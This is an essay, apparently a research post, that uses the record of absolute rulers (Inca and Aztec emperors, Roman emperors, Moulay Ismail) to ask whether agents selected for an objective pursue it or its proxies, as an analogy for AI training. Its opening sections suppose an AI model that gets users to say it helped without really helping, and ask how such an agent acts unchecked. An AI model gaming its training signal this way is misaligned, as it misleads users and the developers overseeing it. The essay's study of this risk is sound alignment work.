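# Do agents with unchecked power pursue what they were selected for? The record of absolute rulers and what it implies for AI

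## What selection favours, what agents want, and how power can separate the two

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because their bearers leave more surviving offspring than others do. It shaped human bodies and also what people want, such as food, sex, rank, safety, company and children. Most people can act on those wants only within limits, because other people stop them or they run out of money. A small number of kings, sultans, emperors and dictators had far fewer limits. They could take land, treasure and women from their subjects, and kill those who objected, with little risk of punishment. What these men did is evidence about whether people want to leave descendants or want things that used to go along with leaving descendants.

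AI safety researchers also have reason to care about this question, because developers produce AI systems by a process that roughly resembles selection. A training algorithm scores a system's behaviour and strengthens whatever scored well. Nobody writes the system's goals by hand. If such a process can produce an agent that wants something other than what the process favours, researchers need to know what that agent does once nobody can stop it.

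In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used human evolution as his main analogy. He argued that selecting apes for genetic fitness did not produce humans who aim at genetic fitness. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. When their descendants became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they kept eating and mating for the same reasons and invented condoms.

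Jacob Cannell objected in 2023 that humans are a great success by evolution's measure because they have made so many copies of their genes. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a post about the dispute, presents both positions. Cannell also wrote that people have long planned to further their bloodlines, and that this was arguably the leading aim of most nobles. Historical records can provide evidence about this claim, and absolute rulers were the nobles with the most freedom to pursue that aim.

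### Why a taste for sugar is not a wish for descendants

Some human ancestors liked ripe fruit a little more than others did, partly because of genes they had inherited. Ripe fruit contains calories and lean years were common, so those who ate more of it were somewhat more likely to survive and raise children. Their children inherited the liking, and after enough generations nearly everyone had it. No one needed to know what a calorie was, or to connect fruit eaten in autumn with a baby born the following summer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes an apple as simply tasting good, so that the brain only has to work out how to get more apples.

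Steven Pinker observes in *Against Nature* that nobody could get too much sweet food before there was a sugar bowl on every table. Now people can, and they still like it even when it ruins their health.

Sweetness, in this story, is a proxy, meaning something an agent wants because it correlated with the selected-for objective while selection was shaping the agent. The selected-for objective is the quantity the selection process favours, which is copies of genes for evolution and the training score for an AI. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, applies this reasoning to AI with an example. A language model that helps its users and one that gets its users to say it helped can earn the same scores in training, so the scores alone do not determine which one the developers get.

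An adaptation executor acts on the wants selection gave it, whether or not they still serve the objective it was selected for. A fitness maximizer understands that objective and chooses whatever serves it best. In Yudkowsky's description, human fitness maximizers would have no interest in sex with birth control. They would eat because they had concluded that food was necessary for reproduction, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, but would kill themselves once they became a net drain on the family's resources.

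Evolution did not produce people like that partly because animals had to eat and mate long before any of them could reason about the consequences. Those that later evolved the ability to reason used it to satisfy the appetites they already had. Another reason is that "leave as many descendants as possible" is useless as an instruction. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, compares a mind built on such a rule to a chess program that consists only of the rule "win". The program also needs a way to evaluate positions and find moves. An animal likewise needs hunger, fear, lust and the ability to spot ripe fruit.

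Evolution favours gene copies, but it doesn't follow that people are, deep down, trying to make them. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) treat that inference as a plain error that confuses the process that built the mind with the machinery inside it. They add that present conditions do not explain an adaptation. An animal behaves usefully today because its surroundings still resemble those of its ancestors in the relevant ways.

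What people want can diverge from what selection favours even in a hunter-gatherer society. Symons cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently taken up tobacco and cannabis. To get half a day's supply, some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk home. Smoking made them poorer, and poorer Efe men were less likely to find wives. The drugs act on brain chemistry that evolved when no such drugs were available, so the habit needs no elaborate evolutionary explanation.

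The post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects that the phrase "selected for fitness" is shorthand and technically incorrect. The objection has some merit, because selection acted on particular traits, such as a sweet tooth, and fitness measures how strongly it did so. The shorthand is harmless as long as readers don't take it to mean that someone set humanity a goal.

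### Hamilton's rule

Selection can favour helping relatives as well as having children, because a gene can also spread when its carrier helps relatives who carry copies of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the trade-off between the two in the early 1960s. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its own genes, through both its offspring and its relatives. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, describes Hamilton's procedure for calculating it. The procedure starts with the number of adult offspring an individual produces and removes whatever part is due to help or harm from others. It then adds the individual's helpful or harmful effects on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by the relatedness between them.

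So a brother's children count for or against a ruler only to the extent that the ruler's own acts increased or reduced their number.

Hamilton's rule states when selection favours a costly act toward a relative:

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the actor loses, B is the number the relative gains, and r is the relatedness between the two. Hamilton (1964) defines r through the chance that a relative carries a replica of a given gene. For a child the chance is one-half, because a parent passes on half of its genes. For a full sibling it is also one-half, because whichever parent the gene came from had an even chance of passing the same copy to the other child. For a half-sibling it is one-quarter, because there is a one-half chance that the gene came from the shared parent and a one-half chance that this parent also passed it to the half-sibling. One more generation between the relatives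 halves the chance again.

| Relative | Relatedness (r) | Offspring the relative must gain for each one the actor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 1/2 | more than 2 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | more than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | more than 4 |
| Half-sibling's child | 1/8 | more than 8 |

Hamilton wrote that an animal following the rule would give its life to save more than two brothers, but not to save fewer.

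The rule applies to harm as well as help, and with rulers harm is the usual case. Where kings keep many wives, most of a prince's brothers are half-brothers. Suppose a sultan kills a half-brother who would otherwise have raised eight children. The loss is weighted at one-quarter, so it equals two of the sultan's own children. (Counting the nephews and nieces directly gives the same result, since eight at one-eighth carry as many gene copies as two children at one-half.) The killing therefore helps spread the sultan's genes if it gains him more than two extra children, for instance by keeping him alive and on the throne. For a full brother with the same prospects, the number is four. If the sultan has a large harem, even a small reduction in danger can gain him that many.

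These sums are rough. Birch grants the theory's critics that inclusive fitness makes sense as a property of one individual only if the effects of different individuals add up independently. At a court they often do not. For example, ten spare brothers may cause a civil war even if one would be harmless.

### Why a count of children does not reveal a motive

Counting a ruler's descendants does not show whether the ruler wanted descendants, because a ruler who wanted something else would often leave many too.

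von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, pooled 288 statistical results from 46 studies. Men of higher status did better on measures such as wives, births and surviving children, with an overall correlation of 0.19. That is modest. It accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation among men, and the matching figure for rank and mating success among other male primates was 0.80. It hardly mattered whether a man's standing came from strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. But these are mostly small societies, and von Rueden and Jaeggi place the peak of the effect in premodern states and empires, where a ruler could control access to a large number of women. A king who cared about nothing except rank, and who thought of children as a noise in the corridor, would probably still have fathered more of them than his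 subjects did.

A love of conquest or wealth leads to many children, because conquest brings captives and wealth brings wives. A love of sex does too, as long as contraception is poor. But a man who wants an heir needs only one or two surviving sons by an acceptable mother, and further sons endanger the succession. If he keeps trying through years of stillbirths and daughters, he may still end up with a large family he never set out to have.

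Symons criticised a well-known example of this mistake. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who had not. Another anthropologist took this as support for the idea that Yanomamö men have an evolved strategy of seeking a reputation for fierceness. Symons replied that the correlation is consistent with almost any human psychology. If there had been no correlation, nobody would have concluded that humans do not strive for what their culture admires. Similarly, he argued, people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks presumably leave more children than people who don't, but that doesn't show what psychological mechanism makes them move.

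A low count can mislead as well. Infertility, disease or an early death will leave a man childless however badly he wanted a family.

Opportunities that people knew about and declined are much better evidence of what they want than any total is. Symons points out that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have many fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because some couples of ordinary means raise very large families, yet few others copy them.

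### Tests that tell the motives apart

No ruler before the twentieth century can have been a fitness maximizer in the full sense, because, as Yudkowsky notes, nobody then had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness. But a ruler who wanted as many descendants as possible would have behaved in much the same way, even if he knew nothing of genes. Pinker thinks practically nobody strives to spread their genes, but he allows as exceptions a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen and the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel laureates. The question is whether absolute rulers came close to wanting this, or wanted rank, pleasure and safety and had children as a result.

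The number of children a ruler fathers rises with the size of his harem only up to a point, because his nights are limited and each woman is fertile on only a few days of the month. Beyond that point, another concubine adds expense but almost no children. A ruler who wanted descendants above all would stop there and spend the money on keeping his existing children alive. One who keeps adding women wants something else from them, such as variety, display, or perhaps the knowledge that other men cannot have them. Selection works on relative numbers, so locking women away from other men does raise the ruler's share of the next generation, but every other family in the realm also gains from the missing births, and his part of the gain is tiny.

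One test of whether a ruler wants descendants is whether he lets his children live, daughters as well as sons. A daughter is related to her father by one-half, as a son is. Favouring sons proves little, since a prince with a harem can produce dozens of grandchildren and a princess cannot. Killing healthy daughters, or forbidding them to marry, is much harder to reconcile with wanting descendants when the treasury could feed thousands. But a ruler who thought that descent ran only through males could give up half his potential descendants and believe he had lost none.

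Whether killing close kin helps a ruler spread his genes depends on how dangerous the victim is and, by Hamilton's rule, on how closely the two are related. A grown half-brother with an army is a threat, and the ruler may well gain more genetically from his death than he loses. An infant half-brother is a threat only later, if at all, and prison might remove the danger while leaving him able to father children. A ruler who kills when confinement would be enough has put his own security, or his peace of mind, ahead of his relatives' reproduction. He loses even more genetically by killing a son, who is twice as closely related to him as a half-brother.

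Another test is whether the ruler passes up easy chances to reproduce. This is the most telling of the tests, for the reason that Symons's modern couples illustrate. If a ruler has any number of women at his disposal, food for all their children and nobody in a position to object, yet keeps to one wife or stops each concubine at a single son, then he values something more than descendants. But chances that look easy can have hidden drawbacks. Extra sons may mean a bloodier succession in which most of them die, and a church may refuse to let a bastard inherit. A chance should count as easy only after someone has checked for such drawbacks.

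How a ruler uses his time and money, and what risks he takes, are the hardest choices to interpret, because almost any spending can serve reproduction indirectly. The army guards the harem, and the palace helps deter men who might storm it. Only his choices at the margin are informative. If a king of fifty can already support any household he likes and still leads one more campaign in person, he is risking the children he could still father for something he values more.

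A ruler who wanted descendants more than anything else should pass all of these tests, as far as his knowledge allowed, so one clear failure is strong evidence that he did not. Passing is weaker evidence that he did, because a strong sexual appetite and ordinary fondness for his children would be enough to pass most of them.

### How unchecked, and which rulers

Unchecked power is the ability to command people and resources with little risk of being stopped or punished. No ruler has had it completely. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that humans frequently cooperate against dominant individuals who coerce them. A ruler's guards, generals, in-laws and brothers are well placed to do so. Power also varies by domain. A king might take any unmarried woman in the country without opposition and still not dare to raise a tax.

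Most of these tests concern reproduction, where many rulers faced almost no checks. In other domains, fear of rivals makes a ruler's motives harder to infer. A ruler who spends heavily on spies and fortresses, or strangles his brothers, may want safety for its own sake, or may need it to keep enjoying everything else, including his children. Comparing secure rulers with insecure ones helps distinguish these motives. If a ruler keeps spending on safety and killing his kin after the danger has passed, he seems to want safety for its own sake.

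Rulers who fought their way up from nothing probably wanted power unusually badly to begin with, so their conduct on the throne is a poor guide to what people in general would do with power. Hereditary rulers are a fairer sample because they got their position by birth.

Some rulers are famous because they had so many children. Chroniclers recorded families of several hundred because such families were astonishing, and in some cases because a large number flattered the king or blackened his name. A collection of these cases leaves out rulers who had few children, so it will suggest that powerful men have enormous families regardless of how many children they typically had. Symons mentions that studies correlating a trait with reproductive success have a related flaw, because they leave out the dead. Princes who died at twenty trying to take a throne left no harems and few records, so looking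 at the survivors makes it seem that ambition led to more children than it did.

The remedy is to examine every ruler in a dynasty, including those with dull reigns. The famous fathers are still useful because they show roughly how many children one man with a palace could have. We need that figure to judge how far short of it the other rulers stopped.

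## Laura Betzig's survey of despots and the dispute over Rome

The anthropologist Laura Betzig made the strongest general claim that rulers used their power to reproduce. Her *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986) starts from the idea that reproduction is the purpose of human life and that people exploit every form of power to achieve it. If that is right, an emperor who conquers a province or raises a tax is indirectly pursuing the same goal as when he keeps a harem.

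To test the idea, Betzig collected accounts of how people resolved conflicts in 104 politically autonomous societies. She reasoned that when two people's interests conflict and nothing forces them to compromise, the stronger one will win. In a society with many ranks, some people are far stronger than others, so the outcomes should be more lopsided. If men also use what they win to reproduce, the winners should have more women. She therefore compared how steep each society's hierarchy was, how far the outcomes of conflicts favoured the powerful, and how many women a powerful man kept.

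Hierarchy, despotism and polygyny rose together. Summers, in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism*, reports that elites in societies with more tiers were more able to kill commoners with impunity and to impose taxes and fines. The historian Walter Scheidel, in his chapter of Morris and Scheidel's *The Dynamics of Ancient Empires* (2009), calls the association among the three very strong. He writes that a good hunter among the Inuit might have two or three women, a Yanomamö headman as many as ten, a chief in the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia up to a hundred, and the Inca emperor perhaps thousands.

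But a king of a million people has more of everything than a village headman does, including horses, cooks and musicians. The correlation between hierarchy and harem size shows that powerful men wanted women and took them, but it doesn't show that they wanted power in order to get women, let alone to have children. Harems would have grown with hierarchy in the same way if they were one luxury among many.

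### The first empires

Betzig's later work drew heavily on the early civilizations, where the numbers are largest. In Summers's summary, Betzig found that emperors had access to thousands of women, noblemen to hundreds, and so on down to large numbers of poor men at the bottom.

The Inca state organised this more thoroughly than most. According to Scheidel, officials took girls of eight to ten from their home districts and kept them in "Houses of the Chosen Women", where they wove cloth and prepared food. Officials in the capital sorted them by birth, looks and aptitude. The emperor chose his secondary wives from the most beautiful and gave others to chiefs as rewards. Felipe Guaman de Ayala wrote in 1613 that a principal noble was allowed fifty women, the leader of a vassal nation thirty, a provincial governor twenty, and lesser chiefs between three and fifteen.

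These allowances match Betzig's account almost perfectly, but the treatment of the emperor's blood relatives among the chosen women does not. They served the cult of the Sun, and the state expected them to stay chaste. A ruler trying to spread his genes would have married them to his nobles and let them have children, unless he feared that their sons would become rivals for the throne.

The Aztec evidence is more favourable to her. Chroniclers credited several Aztec emperors with more than a hundred children each, and the state paid for wet-nurses for the children of nobles during their first five years. A man who wanted descendants would spend money this way, since a mother who doesn't breastfeed can usually conceive again sooner. In Egypt, Ramses II had about ninety known children, by far the most of any pharaoh. The Persian king Artaxerxes II reputedly had 115 sons by concubines as well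 as three legitimate ones. Ancient writers also report that when he died his successor, Artaxerxes III, killed fifty or eighty of his brothers, which would have left far fewer sons to give the old king grandchildren.

Betzig (2012), in *Means, variances, and ranges in reproductive success*, compared such figures with those from smaller societies. The most relevant measure here is the range, the gap between the men with the most and the fewest children. Among hunter-gatherers it was usually in single digits and reached 15 or 16 at most. Among herders and gardeners it reached as high as 80 or 85. In the first agricultural civilizations it reached three digits, because emperors "from Mesopotamia to Peru" fathered hundreds of children.

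A range is limited evidence because a single man sets its upper end. It also tends to grow with the number of men in the society, just as the tallest man in a country is usually taller than the tallest man in a village. Still, however many foragers were sampled, none would have a hundred children, so something about empires made such families possible.

### How many children a harem produces

For most rulers, the sources give a number of women but no reliable number of children, and the two are only loosely related. Folklore and flattery also affect the counts of women. The kings of Asante in West Africa had 3,333 wives by tradition, a figure Scheidel regards as symbolic. One account gives the Persian king Khosrow II 12,000 women, while another gives him 3,000 concubines, plus servants and musicians. Many women in a palace also had other work to do. The number of palace women at Mari, a city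 on the Euphrates, rose from 44 to 232 under King Zimri-Lim, partly because he had captured women from a conquered city. When he wrote to his queen to have her pick thirty more for the harem, he asked for weavers, though he added that they should have no blemish from their toenails to the hair of their heads.

Even an accurate count of concubines is weak evidence of how many children a ruler had. At one woman a night, a king with 3,333 wives would take nine years to spend a night with each. The Bible's figures for Rehoboam, a king of Judah, are more believable: 18 wives, 60 concubines and 88 children, or slightly more than one child per woman. At five births each, the wives alone could have produced about as many, so if the figures are right, the concubines gave him very few children beyond what he could have had without them. Scheidel notes other obstacles, such as infertility, miscarriage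 and infidelity, and concludes that only a man with a large and well-guarded harem could expect to father more than about 20 children.

Borgerhoff Mulder (2024), in *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography*, notes that biologists who watched animals mate used to assume that the males who mated most sired the most young. Paternity tests later showed that the number of offspring a male has can't always be inferred from his observed matings. Borgerhoff Mulder also reviews the early evolutionary studies of human societies, including Betzig's, and finds much of the work coarse. It was mainly correlational, and researchers paid little attention to how the traits developed or passed from one person to another.

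Even if a harem produced as many children as its owner could father, that would not show what he wanted. He might choose young and beautiful women for sex or display rather than for descendants, and sexual jealousy would lead him to guard them with eunuchs whether or not he cared about paternity for its own sake.

Scheidel accepts most of Betzig's evidence but doesn't defend the claim about motives. He writes that men are disposed to seek sexual gratification "rather than children per se", and that conscious motives hardly matter to the theory. The important point for him is that empires let men do things that ordinarily lead to children. He even counts visits to prostitutes who may have used contraceptives, since sex is behaviour of that kind whether or not a birth follows. This makes the thesis much easier to defend, but turns it into a thesis about adaptation executors. A man who pays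 for sex that he knows will produce no child is pursuing the proxy, so the example would count against the claim that he was after descendants.

On conquest, Scheidel finds no evidence that winning new sexual partners figured prominently, or at all, in the official ideologies of ancient empires. He still thinks that empires would not exist without dispositions that evolved because they promoted reproduction, but he concedes that this claim, taken alone, is "almost tautological".

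A few details suggest a ruler who cared about children as such. In 1848 the Asante king introduced one woman to a visiting missionary as his favourite wife, and the missionary learned that the king ranked his wives by how many children they had borne him. This is better evidence that he wanted children than the 3,333 wives are, although it comes from one conversation and children also brought a king prestige.

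### Ordinary men and other mammals

Von Rueden and Jaeggi, who found the pooled correlation of 0.19 between status and reproductive success cited earlier, also broke their results down by marriage system, which helps put rulers in context. The correlation between a man's status and his number of surviving children was about 0.30 where men could have several wives and 0.19 where they could not. Status therefore accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation among men in the first case and 4 per cent in the second.

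Suppose that men in a polygynous society have four surviving children on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely men differ) of three. If the correlation between status and surviving children is 0.30, a man two standard deviations above the average in status would be expected to have just under two extra children. For a king to be expected to have a hundred children, his status would have to be more than a hundred standard deviations above the average, which is absurd. The tendency that von Rueden and Jaeggi measured therefore can't by itself explain a king with a hundred children. His palace, guards and supply of captives let him do something that a successful herdsman can't do even on a small scale.

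This also explains a conflict between their results and Betzig's ranges. Her ranges rise steeply from foragers to farmers, but their correlation was 0.18 both among foragers and among farmers with ploughs and draught animals. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure rests on only 15 results and the difference was not statistically significant. Both findings can be true because a few emperors can greatly widen the range without changing how much status helps everyone else. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that wealth in farming societies helps a man support more children but also gives him a reason to have fewer, since they will need land and money to keep their rank. Only those at the very top may be rich enough to ignore this.

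High status went with more births and more mates. Its link with child survival was much weaker, at 0.08 in polygynous societies and close to zero in monogamous ones. Anyone using his position to maximise descendants would also want to keep his children alive. But fathers in these societies could do little about many causes of child death, so the weak link doesn't prove that they weren't trying.

Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, compared records for 80,223 people in 90 societies with records for 49 other mammal species living in the wild. They measured reproductive skew, which is inequality in the number of surviving offspring among members of one sex. Skew was lower among men than among the males of most other mammals, though still within the mammalian range. The difference in skew between men and women was also smaller than the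 usual difference between the sexes in other mammals.

Part of the explanation is that human fathers supply things that children have to share, such as land and food. In the model that Ross and colleagues use, each woman picks the man who offers her the best prospects, whether or not he already has a wife. Unequal wealth then encourages polygyny, because half of a rich man's farm may be worth more than the whole of a poor man's. But the more a child's survival depends on the farm, the more each additional wife reduces the others' prospects, and polygyny declines. Food doesn't limit an emperor in this way, but the throne still does, because it normally goes to one child.

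At the high end, hunter-gatherer men have 15 or 16 children. If the same was true in earlier times, men's desires evolved when even the most successful had families of roughly that size, so selection could not have adapted those desires to a palace with a thousand women. We should expect a man who suddenly has such a palace to do more of what he already enjoyed, and we have no particular reason to expect him to stop when doing more no longer produces more children.

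### Did Roman masters breed with their slaves?

Rome is the contested case. Its emperors ruled sixty or seventy million people, yet a Roman could have only one wife at a time, and marrying a second woman automatically ended the first marriage. Custom generally treated a concubine as an alternative to a wife. Most ancient peoples around the Mediterranean allowed rich men several wives, so Roman monogamy needs explaining. In a separate article on Greek and Roman monogamy, Scheidel (2009) remarks that the scholars who recognized this, Betzig among them, mostly came from outside ancient history.

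Betzig proposed that Roman men married one woman but had children with many. She relied on ancient biographies for her evidence about the emperors. According to these, Augustus in old age had a passion for deflowering girls, and even his wife helped to collect them; Commodus kept three hundred concubines; and Elagabalus never slept with the same woman twice, except for his wife. Betzig argued that the stories are credible because they agree with one another and with what we know of kings elsewhere.

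Scheidel rejects the first half of that argument. Upper-class writers disliked many of these emperors, and sexual excess was a stock accusation, so the stories may agree only because the writers drew on the same repertoire. He gives more weight to the stories' resemblance to better-documented courts, and he doubts that Romans would have invented them with no experience of what powerful men did. That seems reasonable for sex, but the stories are useless as evidence of reproduction, since Commodus has no recorded children despite his three hundred concubines.

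Betzig has a better case on slaves. A Roman husband who slept with his own slave did not legally commit adultery, and any child she had was also a slave. In the first century, the Stoic philosopher Musonius Rufus complained that some people thought such conduct quite blameless. Roman lawyers took it for granted that owners had children by their slaves. An owner normally could not free a slave under thirty with full legal effect, but the rule made an exception for the owner's natural child. The jurist Ulpian also discussed heirs who found that they had inherited their own father or brothers as property.

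Masters certainly fathered children by slaves. Betzig went further and proposed that they kept slave women in order to breed bastards, that they freed so many slaves because the slaves were often their relatives, and that they favoured slaves who had grown up in the house for the same reason. Scheidel thinks kinship did influence who was freed, and criticises the historian Keith Hopkins for leaving it out. But he finds it impossible to substantiate that owners bought women as breeders. He suggests instead that some women "bred their masters' bastards because they were slaves", meaning that the children resulted from slavery and sexual access and need not have been planned.

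No one knows how many Roman slaves were fathered by their owners. The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate for the American South, cited by Scheidel, that white men had fathered between 4 and 8 per cent of black slaves in the 1850s. He expects the Roman figure to be higher, because Roman owners had no racial or religious scruples to overcome. Even if it were three times the upper estimate, about three-quarters of slaves would have had some other father, so kinship is unlikely to explain most of the freeing.

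The historian Ronald Syme noticed that Roman writers rarely mention aristocrats' bastards, and attributed this to a code of silence. Scheidel takes it as a sign that the elite efficiently kept such children apart from their heirs. He may be right, but writers would also have been silent if there had been few such children, so the silence isn't evidence that there were many.

What a master did with these children is more informative. He could sell them, keep them as servants, free them, leave them money or adopt them. Scheidel argues that fathering slaves raised a man's reproductive success at almost no cost, because the family estate stayed intact and the child added to his property. He may be right about reproductive success, but it is hard to believe that a man who wanted descendants would sell one.

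### The emperors' families

The recorded families of the emperors are small. Thirteen men reigned from Augustus to Marcus Aurelius, not counting the three short-lived emperors of the civil war in AD 69 and Marcus Aurelius's co-ruler. Only two of the thirteen, Vespasian and Marcus Aurelius, passed the throne to a son. Tiberius had one child who reached adulthood. Caligula and Nero each had one daughter, who died very young. Nerva, Trajan and Hadrian have no recorded children, and each adopted an adult man as his successor. They seem to have adopted because they had no sons, since Marcus Aurelius, who had at least thirteen children by his one wife, left the empire to his son Commodus.

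These counts don't include children by slaves, and Betzig could reply that the emperors had many of those. An ex-slave had no hope of becoming emperor, but an emperor could easily have freed such children and given them estates. Ancient biographers, who rarely passed over a scandal, report very little of this kind. One exception is Nymphidius Sabinus, a commander of the imperial guard and the son of a freedwoman, who claimed that Caligula was his father. Low fertility and infant deaths could explain why some emperors had small families, and sexual preference could explain others. Ancient writers describe Trajan and Hadrian as attracted to young men, and Hadrian founded a city in memory of his favourite, Antinous, who had drowned in the Nile.

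Claudius had a son, Britannicus, but he adopted his wife's son Nero, who was slightly older, and advanced him ahead of Britannicus. Nero was a grandson of Claudius's brother, so his relatedness to Claudius was one-eighth, compared with one-half for Britannicus. Ancient historians say that Nero later had Britannicus poisoned. Claudius may have needed the support that came with Nero and his mother, but promoting Nero hurt his own son's prospects.

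Augustus is the hardest case for Betzig to explain. He had one child, Julia, and divorced her mother, Scribonia, almost as soon as Julia was born. His next marriage, to Livia, lasted more than fifty years, but the only child they conceived was premature and did not survive. Divorce was easy and he had already used it, so he could have left Livia for a younger wife at any time. He also put through laws, in 18 BC and AD 9, that restricted what unmarried and childless citizens could inherit and rewarded parents of three or more children. Selection works on relative numbers, so a man trying to spread his own genes would be unlikely to press everyone else to have large families while he had only one child himself.

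Augustus cared about his bloodline. He married Julia to one prospective successor after another and adopted three of her sons, two of whom died before him. But Suetonius reports that when Julia's affairs became a public scandal, he banished her, in her late thirties, and let no man near her without his permission. Some years later he banished her daughter as well, and when the daughter had a baby after her conviction, he refused to let anyone acknowledge or rear it. The baby was his great-grandchild and he could easily have afforded to raise it, but he cared more about the disgrace.

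## Moulay Ismail of Morocco and Fath-Ali Shah of Persia

The Roman emperors left small families, so they are poor evidence for the view that power serves reproduction. The two best-documented examples that support it are Moulay Ismail, sultan of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, and Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia from 1797 to 1834. Moulay Ismail reportedly had more than 800 children, and Fath-Ali Shah had about 260.

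The figures for Moulay Ismail come mainly from Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who first visited Morocco in 1704. Busnot reported that the sultan had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. The wives' daughters were allowed to live, but midwives smothered the concubines' daughters at birth. Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, calculated from this report that he had fathered 1,171 children in the first 32 years of his 55-year reign. They estimated about 571 daughters for the 600 sons, because slightly more than half of all babies are boys.

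### Could one man father 1,171 children?

The psychologist Dorothy Einon doubted it. She argued that a woman is fertile only 12.5 per cent of the time, that 8 per cent of women are infertile, that sex at the right time leads to conception in 58 per cent of cases, and that 15 to 20 per cent of pregnancies fail. Multiplying these figures gives about one birth for every eighteen copulations, so a man who had sex once a day for 32 years would have about 640 children.

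R. G. Gould replied in 2000 that Einon had underestimated young women's fertility, miscounted the years the sultan had available, and assumed that sperm survive only about half as long as they do.

Oberzaucher and Grammer tried to settle the matter with a computer simulation. Their program starts with 504 women, each at a random point in her menstrual cycle. Each time the simulated sultan has sex, the program calculates the chance of conception from the woman's cycle day and her fertility. In some runs it also lowers that chance by 1.52 per cent a year to account for the ageing of his sperm. A woman who conceives is unavailable for 18 months, to allow for pregnancy and breastfeeding. The program then reduces the number of children to account for miscarriages and early deaths.

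Two further settings in the program make the sultan more likely to father children. One is a religious taboo on sex during menstruation, which keeps him away from women on five days when they are unlikely to conceive. The other is "ovulation detection", which lets him unknowingly favour fertile women. The strength of this preference is based on experiments in which people choosing between photographs of a woman picked the one from her fertile days about 60 per cent of the time.

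The answer depends heavily on the chance of conception on each day of the menstrual cycle, and Oberzaucher and Grammer took these chances from three models. The Wilcox–Weinberg model uses data from couples in a medical study, and the Barrett–Marshall model uses data from couples who relied on body temperature for birth control. The third, by Wolfgang Jöchle, uses data on German soldiers' wives who saw their husbands only briefly during the world wars, and on pregnancies that followed rape. Jöchle concluded that infrequent sex and strong emotion might trigger ovulation.

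| Conception model | Copulations a day needed for 1,171 children, at random | The same, with all constraints | Children in 32 years at one copulation a day, with ageing sperm and no ovulation detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox–Weinberg | 1.97 | 1.43 | 415 |
| Barrett–Marshall | 2.30 | 1.63 | 367 |
| Jöchle | 0.83 | 0.83 | 898 |

With all constraints applied, the sultan needed 0.83 to 1.63 copulations a day, and Oberzaucher and Grammer concluded that Busnot's report could be true. In Live Science's *Sultan of Schwing*, Oberzaucher called the calculations "as conservative as possible".

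That is too strong. The constraints include ovulation detection, which makes the task much easier, and the lowest figure depends entirely on Jöchle's model, which is based on wartime pregnancies and pregnancies after rape. Oberzaucher and Grammer prefer this model because sex was also rare for each of the sultan's concubines, but such pregnancies are poor data for estimating how often sex leads to conception. The other two models roughly agree with Einon. At one copulation a day, with no constraints, they give 583 and 502 children, slightly fewer than her figures imply.

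If those models are right, the sultan needed to have sex about ten times a week for 32 years. In *The man with 1000 children*, the anthropologist Greg Downey (2014) doubts that anyone knows what this would do to a man's fertility. He cites an experiment in which men went from 3.5 to 8.6 ejaculations a week and produced fewer sperm in total. In another, men who ejaculated every eight hours went from almost 300 million sperm the first time to 50 million or fewer from the third time on. Moulay Ismail also spent much of his first fifteen years as sultan fighting a nephew and several brothers for the throne. If he was away from his harem for a third of the 32 years, he needed to have sex more than twice a day on average the rest of the time.

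Several hundred children is therefore believable, and 1,171 is about the most that one man could father. Few of them were probably other men's. The sultan reportedly strangled women in his harem whom he suspected of adultery, or had their breasts cut off or their teeth pulled out, and men risked death by looking at any of the women.

### What the other women were for

Oberzaucher and Grammer also ran the simulation with harems of 1 to 200 women. The number of children stopped rising at about 65 women in the Barrett–Marshall model, 70 in the Wilcox–Weinberg model and 110 in the Jöchle model.

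A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. To have 1,171 children in 32 years, the sultan needed about 37 births a year. Each birth makes a woman unavailable for 18 months, so about 55 women would be pregnant or nursing at any one time. He also needed enough other women that one was always available. Adding more women beyond that would only make each of them wait longer between pregnancies.

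The equations in the paper imply a somewhat higher limit. The curves Oberzaucher and Grammer fitted to their results peak at about 130, 133 and 149 women, and reach only 81 to 93 per cent of the peak at the harem sizes given in the text. Neither set of numbers is exact. The fitted curves are quadratics, so they have to fall after their peak even though extra women can't reduce the number of children. They also predict about 90 to 130 children for a sultan with no women. But even the highest estimate is less than a third of the 504 women Busnot reported, which leaves at least 350 who added nothing to the number of Ismail's children.

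Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that the sultan may have kept the extra women to stop other men from having children with them. This would have helped his genes very little. If Morocco had a million women of childbearing age and he locked away 400 he did not need, the next generation would be 0.04 per cent smaller, and his share of it would rise in proportion. For a man with 1,171 children, that is worth about half an extra child, and he would have had to feed and guard the 400 women for decades.

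Moulay Ismail also helped other men have children, on a far larger scale than he prevented it. He arranged for the soldiers of his slave army, the Black Guard, to marry women raised in his palaces, and by some accounts the army grew to as many as 150,000 men. A ruler who wanted to stop other men from having children would not have arranged marriages for his own troops.

Possessiveness explains the extra women better. Concubines had to leave the harem at 30, when they could still have had several more children, but they could still be punished for adultery. The sultan had given up any chance of children by these women and still would not let another man have them. A taste for young women and for variety would account for much of the rest, as would the prestige of owning 500 concubines. All of these are proxies that would have led a man in a village to have more children, but in Meknes, the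 sultan's capital, they mostly led to a bigger harem.

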